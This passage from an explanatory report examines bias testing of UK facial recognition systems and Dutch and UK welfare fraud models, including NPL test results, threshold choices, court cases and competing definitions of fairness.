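NPL called the software equitable at a threshold of 55, where it wrongly flagged one Asian man, one Black man and one Black woman. The published rates imply that the woman accounted for five of the seven false alerts. At a threshold of 50, it wrongly flagged ten people, and the difference between groups became significant.

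The criterion's wording had changed since 2023, and a difference now counted against the software only if it was both statistically significant and serious enough to matter. NPL judged seriousness partly by College of Policing guidance, which suggests a false positive rate below one in 1,000. For Black women at threshold 55, the estimated rate on a watchlist of 18,000 was about one in 1,200. The standard error was as large as the estimate, so the true rate could easily have been above one in 1,000. The software still passed because the difference was not statistically significant.

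NPL acknowledged in the report that fewer participants would have reduced the test's power to detect differences. Even 401 participants were too few to compare groups at 55, the threshold Essex used. The results at a threshold of 45 are more informative about bias because more errors occurred. At 45, the false positive rate was nearly 30 times higher for Black participants than for white ones, and that ratio may well persist at 55. The practical risk is still small on a short watchlist. With 1,800 images, about the size Essex typically uses, a false positive rate of 0.54% falls to about one in 18,500.

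### Different results in Chelmsford

Essex Police began using Corsight without an independent test of its own. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) lists the evidence the force had at the time, mainly results from two US government tests in 2022, passed on by the supplier, and a two-day trial with police officers. An earlier assessment by the force said it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above to treat groups equally. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, Big Brother Watch noticed that this number came from NPL's test of NeoFace. A threshold is a point on one product's scoring scale, so a safe value for Corsight can't be inferred from a safe value for NeoFace.

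University of Cambridge researchers then tested the system on the street in February 2025, with 188 actors walking past the force's cameras in Chelmsford. At threshold 55 it recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, compared with 89% in NPL's test. Differences in cameras, light and settings could have contributed, and NPL had made recognition easier by using clear photographs taken the same day. Essex also recorded only four false alerts among the 2.6 million faces scanned by early 2026, whereas NPL's rates would imply roughly 50 with the force's average list of about 2,000 faces. This may be partly because a camera set-up that misses half the people it should recognise also produces fewer false matches, and the count of faces may include the same person several times.

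The Cambridge researchers found that the system recognised Black participants significantly more often than other participants. NPL had seen only part of this gap and judged it not significant. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people the system wrongly identified were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. The researchers thought this was unlikely to be due to chance alone. Yet Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge result or with NPL's results at thresholds of 50 and below.

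The force acted on the research, keeping its cameras off while it consulted Corsight, its ethics committee and the police chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor. Taylor advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need, and against going above 55 because the system would miss more dangerous offenders. Essex kept 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the company's announcement that the next 353,000 scans produced no false matches. By the rule of three, if each scan were independent, the true false-match rate could still be up to about one in 118,000, which is very low. But the total does not show the rate for any ethnic group.

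### Testing again on the same faces

Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* confirms that NPL reused the method and the 2022 footage from the NeoFace study, so a force can compare the two products on the same faces and streets. Reusing the footage also avoids recruiting hundreds of people for every new version. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) also used the footage to test the national police database's search tool.

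But each further test tries another product on the same people. If the 111 Black participants include few faces that software tends to confuse with others, every product will look more accurate than it is. The limit from the rule of three also stays at 2.7% however often NPL repeats the test. The footage shows only bright summer days, so a product that fails in winter light could pass every time.

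Choosing between products on one dataset also risks picking one that did well by chance. If ten products would each wrongly flag 2.7% of Black people, each would have about a 5% chance of making no errors on these 111 participants. If their errors were unrelated, there would be a 40% chance that at least one had a perfect record. A force that bought that product would think it was unusually fair, when it was no better than the other nine.

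Developers could also tune their software to the footage if they obtained it, or if NPL gave them detailed results and let them try again. The published averages contain too little detail to help them much, so for now this matters less than the lack of new faces. NPL could keep the 2022 footage for comparing products and require a further test on new participants, whom no developer has seen, before a force uses the chosen product. The Chelmsford test suggests that a single force can arrange this, though 188 people would again be enough to detect only large differences in false alerts.

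## 2024 to 2026: a biased search tool that stayed in use

In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the face search on the Police National Database was more likely to suggest wrong matches when officers searched for women, Black people or anyone aged 40 or under. They ordered a stricter threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the order a month later because forces complained of getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey used internal police documents to reveal the reversal in December 2025, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. South Wales Police had lost *Bridges* because it never looked for bias, whereas this dispute is about how the police responded to a test that found it.

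### What the test found

Police start a search with a picture of someone they want to identify, often from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. Software from Cognitec compares it with about 19 million custody photographs and lists the most similar ones that score above the threshold. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports about 25,000 searches a month. It dates the service to 2013, while Wilding and Boffey date it to 2014.

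The Home Office upgraded the software in 2021, the year after *Bridges*. In the department's own tests in 2022, the software made seven times as many correct matches as before, but it also produced more false positives for women than for men, and its results varied between racial groups. The department therefore had a warning roughly two years before police chiefs raised the threshold. It commissioned an independent test from NPL in winter 2023.

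The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes that test, which reused the photographs from the NeoFace study. The laboratory searched for about 400 participants among 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,513 searches, the set included a photograph of the participant. In another 3,914 it did not, so any of those searches that returned somebody counted as a false positive.

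| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. Wilding and Boffey describe the gap between Black and white women as almost a hundredfold. The figure for white women amounts to about one false match in 800 searches, so the exact ratio is very uncertain, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

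At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches in this test, but it missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. Missing a suspect does not harm the suspect, but it can leave a victim's case unsolved.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office says that, at the police's setting, the search finds the right person over 99% of the time when they are in the database. Based on NPL's results, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office also wrote that the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances". Those circumstances include searches for Black women who have no custody photograph.

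### Who gets wrongly listed

Live facial recognition puts passers-by at risk of a false match, while a database search puts at risk people whose old custody photographs resemble the person police are looking for. These people usually share that person's sex and ethnic group, so who is wrongly listed depends largely on whom police search for.

NPL estimated the size of this effect from the top-ranked wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70. It first assumed equal numbers of searches for each group, then searches in proportion to recent arrests.

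| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong candidates, equal searches | Share of wrong candidates, searches follow arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 4% | 29% |

Changing the mix of searches cuts Black women's share of the wrong candidates from 37% to 9% and raises white men's from 4% to 29%. NPL concluded that the mix can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. Even with an unbiased algorithm, most of the wrong candidates would come from the groups the police search for most. However, the last column still shows the algorithm's bias, since Black women would be the subject of 1% of searches but make up 9% of the wrong candidates, while white men would be the subject of 69% of searches but make up 29%.

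A higher threshold makes these shares more unequal but reduces the number of wrong candidates in every group. With no threshold, every search returns a candidate. If searches follow arrests, about 40 in every 1,000 would wrongly put a Black woman at the top of the list. At a threshold of 0.70, only about 12 would, although Black women's share of all wrong candidates rises from 4% to 9%. A police force that looked only at the shares might wrongly conclude the stricter setting was worse for Black women.

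### A hundred times more faces

The real database is about 105 times larger than NPL's test set, and more photographs mean more chances of a false match. The increase would differ by group. NPL used about 30,000 photographs from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white men and women). If the national database follows the arrest figures, it holds about 190,000 photographs of Black women, six times as many as the test set, and about 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many.

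NPL's rates therefore can't be applied directly to real searches. At 0.80, up to about half of searches for Black women who are not in the real database might return a wrong face. NPL saw no false matches for white men at that threshold, but it tested only 86 of them, too few to show much about a list 400 times longer. False matches are probably much more common in real use than in the test, and the gap between groups may be narrower.

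The test photographs were also better than most that police use. They were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and included portraits and selfies but no CCTV stills. NPL warned that police might need to adjust the threshold for poorer images.

### Why the leads fell

The stricter threshold reduced the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. In the laboratory, the software had still found 92% of the people it should have found at a threshold of 0.90. Either most of the lost possible matches were false, or the software is far worse at recognising people in real images than in NPL's test images.

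It matters a lot which explanation is right, as the invented example below shows. Both columns reproduce the fall from 56% to 14% in 1,000 searches and assume no false matches at the stricter setting.

| Per 1,000 searches | Images as good as NPL's | Much poorer images |
|---|---|---|
| Person is in the database | 152 | 500 |
| Right person found, looser setting | 151 | 450 |
| Only wrong people found, looser setting | 409 | 110 |
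| Right person found, stricter setting | 140 | 140 |
| Right people lost by the change | 11 | 310 |

In the first column, the police lost 11 correct leads but avoided 409 searches that turned up only the wrong people, which is an excellent trade-off. In the second, they lost more than two-thirds of their correct leads. Nothing Wilding and Boffey quote from the documents shows which column is closer to the truth.

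There is some evidence for each explanation, and both probably played a part. The database is so large that many false matches are likely. On the other hand, only 2% of Police Scotland's searches return a potential match, which Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes to image quality. But the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* also covers searches of a database of child abuse images, and the Scottish police may count a match differently.

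The police could have settled this with old cases. They could have taken a few hundred crimes for which they had a usable picture of the suspect but had identified the person by other means, such as fingerprints or DNA. Running those pictures through the search at each threshold would have shown how often it found the right person. Running them again with the suspect's own photographs hidden from the search would have shown how often it returned only wrong people. These tests would have needed no new volunteers and put nobody under suspicion.

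### The argument over the reversal

The police had a serious reason to worry, because at 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% in the share producing a lead means about 10,500 fewer searches with a lead each month. Some of those would concern rapes and other violent crimes. The NPCC documents called the search "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit". The Home Office says a match is only intelligence, which officers must back up with other evidence before acting. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The equality duty also lets a public body decide how much weight to give a bias it has properly considered.

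Pete Fussey, who had observed the London trials, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and doubted that the decision would survive in court. Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), speaking for the elected commissioners and deputy mayors who oversee police forces, said in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design". Nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a wrong match.

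The same NPCC documents accepted that the stricter threshold significantly reduced the bias, so the police knew they would lose that reduction by going back to the looser one. They seem to have known much less about the benefit, because a count of possible matches includes false ones. They could have tried an intermediate threshold of 0.85, where NPL found 97.4% of the right people and few false matches, or kept the looser threshold only for the most serious crimes, with a senior officer's approval. Either might have been easier to defend than restoring the old setting for every search.

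The police and the Home Office also kept the problem from people who could have challenged the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before the Home Office published NPL's results on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs had been told. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the police and the Home Office. Preston and colleagues complained that nobody had told the affected communities either.

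### What inspectors found

By the time the Home Office published the results, it had asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the search. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, summarises the inspectors' findings of November 2026 in *Facial recognition technology* (2026). In some cases officers had placed "excessive reliance on potential matches" without making enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, and some had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

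These findings weaken the police's defence of the reversal, which was that officers would catch the software's mistakes. If a search is not recorded, nobody can later trace a wrongful suspicion back to it, so the absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak reassurance. Keeping photographs too long also puts people at risk of a false match after they should have been removed from the database.

The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the threshold change. The two percentages may not cover the same systems, but the number of searches is close to the Home Office's estimate for the national database. If they are comparable, the police have either started submitting better images or are now using a looser setting than the one they went back to in 2024.

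The ICO has also audited a sample of forces that use facial recognition. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports mixed compliance with data protection law.

### The replacement

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, to replace Cognitec's. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, bidders competed partly on how their algorithms performed in the department's own test environment. NPL then tested the winning algorithm on the same people and photographs as before.

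In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) reported that the lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 on Idemia's scale and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051. Any threshold between those scores produced no missed or false matches. Differences between groups appeared only outside that range. When NPL lowered the threshold until 5% of searches for people who were not in the database returned a match, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. NPL did not find the differences by ethnicity and sex significant.

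Idemia's algorithm should also work better on a database as large as the real one. In NPL's test, the false positive rate roughly halved with every 150 points added to the threshold. If that trend continued, a threshold of 3,500 would return a wrong face in only about 0.5% of searches for people absent from a database of 19 million. This is a rough extrapolation, but it leaves a much larger margin for error than Cognitec's results did. A more important unknown is how the algorithm scores blurred CCTV stills, because correct matches from poor images could score below 3,500.

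A test on 401 people can also produce a perfect score while missing errors that affect small groups. CaraComp cites a finding, covered by the Federation of American Scientists, about the system that performed best in March 2025. Its false positive rate for women over 65 from West Africa was 358 times its rate for men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50. NPL's sample included only 60 Black women, and its oldest age group ran from 42 to 76, so its test could not have detected a problem confined to the oldest Black women.

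In its summary, the Home Office said only that the new algorithm "can be used" at settings with no significant variation between groups. It promised to monitor the service and reconsider the settings if necessary. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) goes further and describes the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", which is a more general claim than NPL's test supports.

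The replacement is also late. In December 2025 the department expected to start operational testing early in 2026 and to have the algorithm in service that year. By November 2026 it was promising that forces could start using it "from next year". The delay makes the 2024 reversal more serious, because the looser threshold might have been a short stopgap but has now lasted more than two years, unless the police have since changed it without saying so.

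### A mistaken stop and a narrow case

While the database search stayed in use, the High Court heard the second major challenge to live facial recognition in England and Wales. The first claimant was Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker whom cameras wrongly flagged near London Bridge station in February 2024. According to Holgate and Farbey (2026) in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the software had matched him to his brother, who was on bail for allegedly inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. The officers doubted that Thompson was the man they wanted but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest.

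A laboratory test would probably not have predicted this error. Brothers often look alike, but NPL's participants were mostly film extras, whose relatives were unlikely to be among the custody photographs. The one pair of identical twins in the test produced unusually high similarity scores, and NPL excluded comparisons between the twins from its false match figures. Excluding them is reasonable when testing software on strangers, but watchlists can contain the relatives of people who walk past the cameras. The incident also shows the limits of the human check, since Thompson still had to prove who he was even though the officers suspected that the software was wrong.

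Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy under which this happened. The Metropolitan Police reviewed the policy, replaced it in September 2024 and paid Thompson a settlement. Thompson and Carlo then challenged the new policy, arguing that it gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for.

The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the new policy allows deployments in only three cases: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. The policy also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior authorisation. The judges held that these rules fixed the faults that made the South Wales deployments unlawful in *Bridges*.

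The judges stressed that they were not concerned with the merits of the technology. The claimants did not rely on the equality duty or argue that the cameras were disproportionate, and the court refused to admit expert reports on the technology's reach and effectiveness because they did not help to answer the legal question. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the case's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, went further than the judgment when he said, in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, that it showed "fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design from the beginning".

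The judgment therefore leaves the equality duty as it stood after *Bridges*. A future case would have to decide whether a force that has measured a bias in a tool may keep using it because it produces more leads.

### Croydon and the missing comparison

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police piloted live facial recognition in Croydon, south London, using fixed cameras that staff monitored remotely while officers waited nearby to make stops. The Home Office reports 173 arrests, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. Recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

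The arrests are evidence of benefit, although officers might have found some of these people later by other means. The force also said the system scanned almost half a million faces and raised one false alert. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that outsiders could not check these figures because the force had not released its full evaluation. The force told Statewatch that an annual report due around October 2026 would include information on the pilot.

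The fall in crime is much harder to interpret, because the Home Office does not say what happened in similar places without cameras. If crime fell by 8% in comparable town centres over the same months, Croydon did only about 3% better than expected. If it rose by 3% in those places, the cameras might have cut crime in Croydon by about 13%.

Crime could also have fallen for other reasons. The pilot put extra officers on the streets, and they might have deterred offenders without any cameras. If the force chose Croydon after an unusually bad year, crime would probably have fallen anyway. Some offenders may have moved to nearby streets, so an evaluation would need to count crime there too.

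Fixed cameras make a fair comparison unusually easy. The force could have randomly chosen which weeks to switch them on and kept the same number of officers on patrol throughout. Any extra arrests in the weeks when they were on would then be due to the cameras. Measuring the effect on crime would instead require comparing several areas, because any deterrent effect might carry over into the weeks when the cameras were off.

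The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of vans with live facial recognition cameras. If the vans arrive in stages, the Home Office could randomly choose which waiting areas get them first, and compare crime there with crime in the areas still waiting until the rest arrive.

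## 2020 to 2026: welfare agencies start to test

SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined people's records from many agencies to pick out possible benefit and tax fraudsters. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it breached the right to private life. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so nobody outside could check whether it discriminated. Eleven months later the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government, and some welfare agencies began to test their models for bias. Amsterdam built a model that was meant to be fair, tested it, corrected it, tried it on real applicants and then dropped it. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) kept using its model after finding large disparities in it.

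### Models nobody had tested

Poor checking was common. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the national government, examined nine government algorithms against the same basic requirements, and six failed. It found risks including bias and weak control over how the algorithms performed.

Rotterdam used a risk score from 2017 to 2021 and investigated the welfare recipients who scored highest, according to the project page *Rotterdam risk score*. The city later admitted that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, a group of investigative journalists, spent two years pursuing the training data, the model file and the code, according to its *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. It then ran the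 test, which Rotterdam could have done before it scored anyone, and found bias against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

### Why "fair" needs a definition first

A bias test compares groups on some measure, and a tool can pass on one measure and fail on another. Suppose two groups each make 1,000 claims, and 20% of group A's claims and 10% of group B's are wrong. In both groups, the tool catches half of the wrong claims and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones.

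| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Correct claims flagged | 80 | 90 |
| True positive rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all claims flagged | 18% | 14% |
| Share of flags that are right | 56% | 36% |

The model makes errors at the same rate in both groups, which meets one common definition of fairness. But a flag on someone in group B is much more likely to be a mistake, which is unfair to group B under another common definition.

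The deployer could fix this with a stricter threshold for group B. If the model then caught 40 wrong claims in that group and flagged 32 correct ones, flags would be right 56% of the time in both groups. But the false positive rate for group B would fall to 3.6%, so an honest claimant in group A would be nearly three times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B. The model would also miss more of group B's wrong claims.

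The conflict arises because wrong claims are more common in one group than in the other. If the model has the same true and false positive rates for both groups, a larger share of flagged claims will be wrong in the group with more wrong claims, unless the model never flags a correct claim. Better data can narrow several gaps at once, but no adjustment can close them all.

An agency that chooses its fairness measure after seeing the results can therefore nearly always find one by which the tool looks fair. Choosing the measure beforehand also forces officials to say which kind of mistake worries them most.

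### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker looked for irregularities and sent suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find real errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account of a joint investigation by Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*.

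Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, past benefits and the number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and its designers tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

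The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. If officials had been too suspicious of some groups, the model could learn the same bias.

Amsterdam chose its definition of fairness deliberately. It wanted the same share of all the people in each group to be investigated without cause. Lighthouse calls this measure the false positive share. It differs from the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people whose applications were in order. The city argued that its measure spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, whereas comparing how often flags were right mainly concerned efficiency. Its measure is also easier to test, because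 staff need to check only the applications that the model flags.

The table shows Lighthouse's figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on foreigners by the first three measures but harder on Dutch citizens by the last, since flags on them were more often wrong. These figures imply that about 47% of Dutch citizens and 60% of foreigners in this data were investigation-worthy, and with rates that different the measures were bound to conflict.

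The city's measure also permits some inequality. If the false positive share had been 13.7% in both groups, a foreigner with a correct application would still have had a 34% chance of a wrong flag, against 26% for a Dutch citizen, because a smaller proportion of the foreign group had correct applications.

### The first test and the correction

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

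The team also measured bias among its own caseworkers, which deployers rarely do. The caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's bias, and were less biased overall than the model.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. Suppose the data hold 100 Western cases, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western cases, 60 of them investigation-worthy. In one common version of the method, each investigation-worthy Western case counts as 1.25 cases and each investigation-worthy non-Western case as 0.83. The two weights are swapped for cases that were in order. Half of each group then counts as investigation-worthy, so facts that merely indicate where someone comes from no longer help the model predict which cases are investigation-worthy.

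After this correction, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But flags on foreigners had already been right more often than flags on Dutch citizens, and that gap grew. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

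Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the correction might balance the overall figures and still leave the model unfair to groups such as migrant women. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients, had objected earlier. Its feedback led the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, saying the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

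Amsterdam went ahead, and its entry in the national algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide.

### The pilot

From June to August 2023 the corrected model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and its flags led to investigations. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

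Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which fits the city's use of training data in which half of the applications were bad. Suppose a model catches half of the bad applications and wrongly flags a quarter of the good ones. Two-thirds of its flags are right if half of all applications are bad, but only 18% are right if a tenth are bad. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of wrong flags.

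The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, that would be about 80 men, compared with 98 women. A gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. If the model wrongly flagged a larger share of people, chance is a less likely explanation.

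The two accounts of the investigation also differ on how applications were screened. Lighthouse says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the Pulitzer Center text, a person reviewed each application at the same time. If Lighthouse is right, the city gave up its best comparison just when the test began to affect people. It could have kept a comparison by randomly assigning applications to the model or a caseworker.

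Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to refine it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

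### Did testing work, or should nobody build such tools?

One reading is that the tests worked. The city set goals for the model, found that it did not meet them, and stopped after three months. The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, ran its childcare model for years without comparing how often it wrongly flagged people in different groups.

De Zwart draws the opposite lesson, arguing that Amsterdam used everything in what he calls the responsible-AI tool kit and still put a bad idea into practice. He thinks it is wrong to judge people by data on past behaviour when nobody can predict what they will do. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, complained that the council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, after years of work. She also said that the many protocols had hidden political questions, such as when profiling is justified.

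The pilot is weak evidence that such tools can't be made to work. The city could have changed the threshold, and it did not run the model for long enough to know whether the new bias was real. De Zwart's point about combined groups is stronger. If migrant mothers made up 3% of the pilot, there would have been 48 of them. A model that wrongly flagged 10% of them would have made about five mistakes, too few for any city to learn much from. A city would need years of applications to check such groups, and it would have to start again whenever it changed the model.

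Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that discrimination can only really be established once it has occurred. Amsterdam's first test is a partial counterexample, since it exposed a large bias without causing any applicant to be investigated.

That also makes the live pilot harder to defend. Lighthouse Reports describes only one round of checks without consequences for applicants, and it covered flags from the model before the correction. The city could have tested the corrected model this way on a few months of newer applications. Experts would have had to check the new flags, because the corrected model would have flagged some people the first model had not. This test would probably have revealed the excess of flags and perhaps the reversed bias.

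After stopping the model, the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own measurements, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this difficult to accept, and Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials. Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised by the bias and said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory.

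On balance, the first reading fits the evidence better. The tests gave the city good reason to drop this model and would have given it reason to keep a better one. But testing could not resolve some people's objection to being profiled at all, and the city should have settled that dispute before it spent four years on the model.

### The Universal Credit advances model

Universal Credit is the UK's main working-age benefit. New claimants wait weeks for their first payment, and those who can't manage until then may ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Since May 2022 it has used a machine-learning model to look for fraud in advance requests, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

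DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), describes a model that sends high-risk requests for advances to an official, who approves or refuses them. Officials also receive a random sample of low-risk requests, and nobody tells them the score or that a model sent the case. The Home Office's visa-streaming tool lacked this safeguard, so DWP officials' decisions are much better evidence about the model than visa refusals were about that tool.

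DWP found that requests the model flagged were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in its control sample. It said the sample combined low-risk and high-risk requests in equal proportions. If that meant the sample was half low-risk and half high-risk, the ratio could not exceed two, so DWP presumably sampled the same fraction of each group, which would make the sample representative of all requests.

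Most of a model's flags can be wrong even if it is 2.9 times better than chance. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances total between £0 and £60 million a year, or at most 7.5% of the money advanced. If a similar share of requests involves fraud or error, at most about 22% of the model's flags would be correct. The assessment gives only ratios, so the actual share of correct flags is not public.

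The model's direct savings are small. Peter Schofield, the department's most senior civil servant, told MPs that it had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, or around £700 for each of the roughly 7,000 requests it identified and officials then refused (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). He credited DWP's controls as a whole with preventing far more fraud, but added that DWP had no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests were fraudulent. The control sample could provide a rough estimate if it is large enough.

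### What DWP's fairness test found

DWP compared how often the model referred each group to an official and how often the official then refused the advance. The table shows some of the results as ratios. The comparison group is people aged 35 to 44 for the age rows, UK nationals for the nationality row and single claimants for the couples row.

| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral ended in refusal |
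|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The model was nearly three times as likely to refer people aged 55 to 65, yet officials refused them much less often. By almost any definition, the model disadvantaged this group. The referral ratio was 49 for claimants aged 66 and over, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

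Whether the tool was biased against foreign nationals depends on how bias is measured. Officials refused referred foreign nationals about as often as referred UK nationals, so referrals were about equally accurate for both groups. But by Amsterdam's measure, foreign nationals were about 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly referred. Amsterdam sent its own model back for correction over a 30% gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

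DWP used neither definition. It called a result good if the two ratios moved in the same direction, so couples passed because both of their ratios were below one. But the model referred couples 83% as often as single people, while referrals that ended in refusal were only about 20% as common among couples' requests as among single people's. Considering the size of the ratios as well as their direction would have flagged couples as a problem.

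DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and decided to keep using the model while it was retrained. It had some grounds for this. A referral that ended in approval delayed payment by a median of one day, far milder than a home visit in Amsterdam, and people who were refused could apply again or appeal. However, as with the visa tool, the analysis counts a wrongful refusal as a success for the model.

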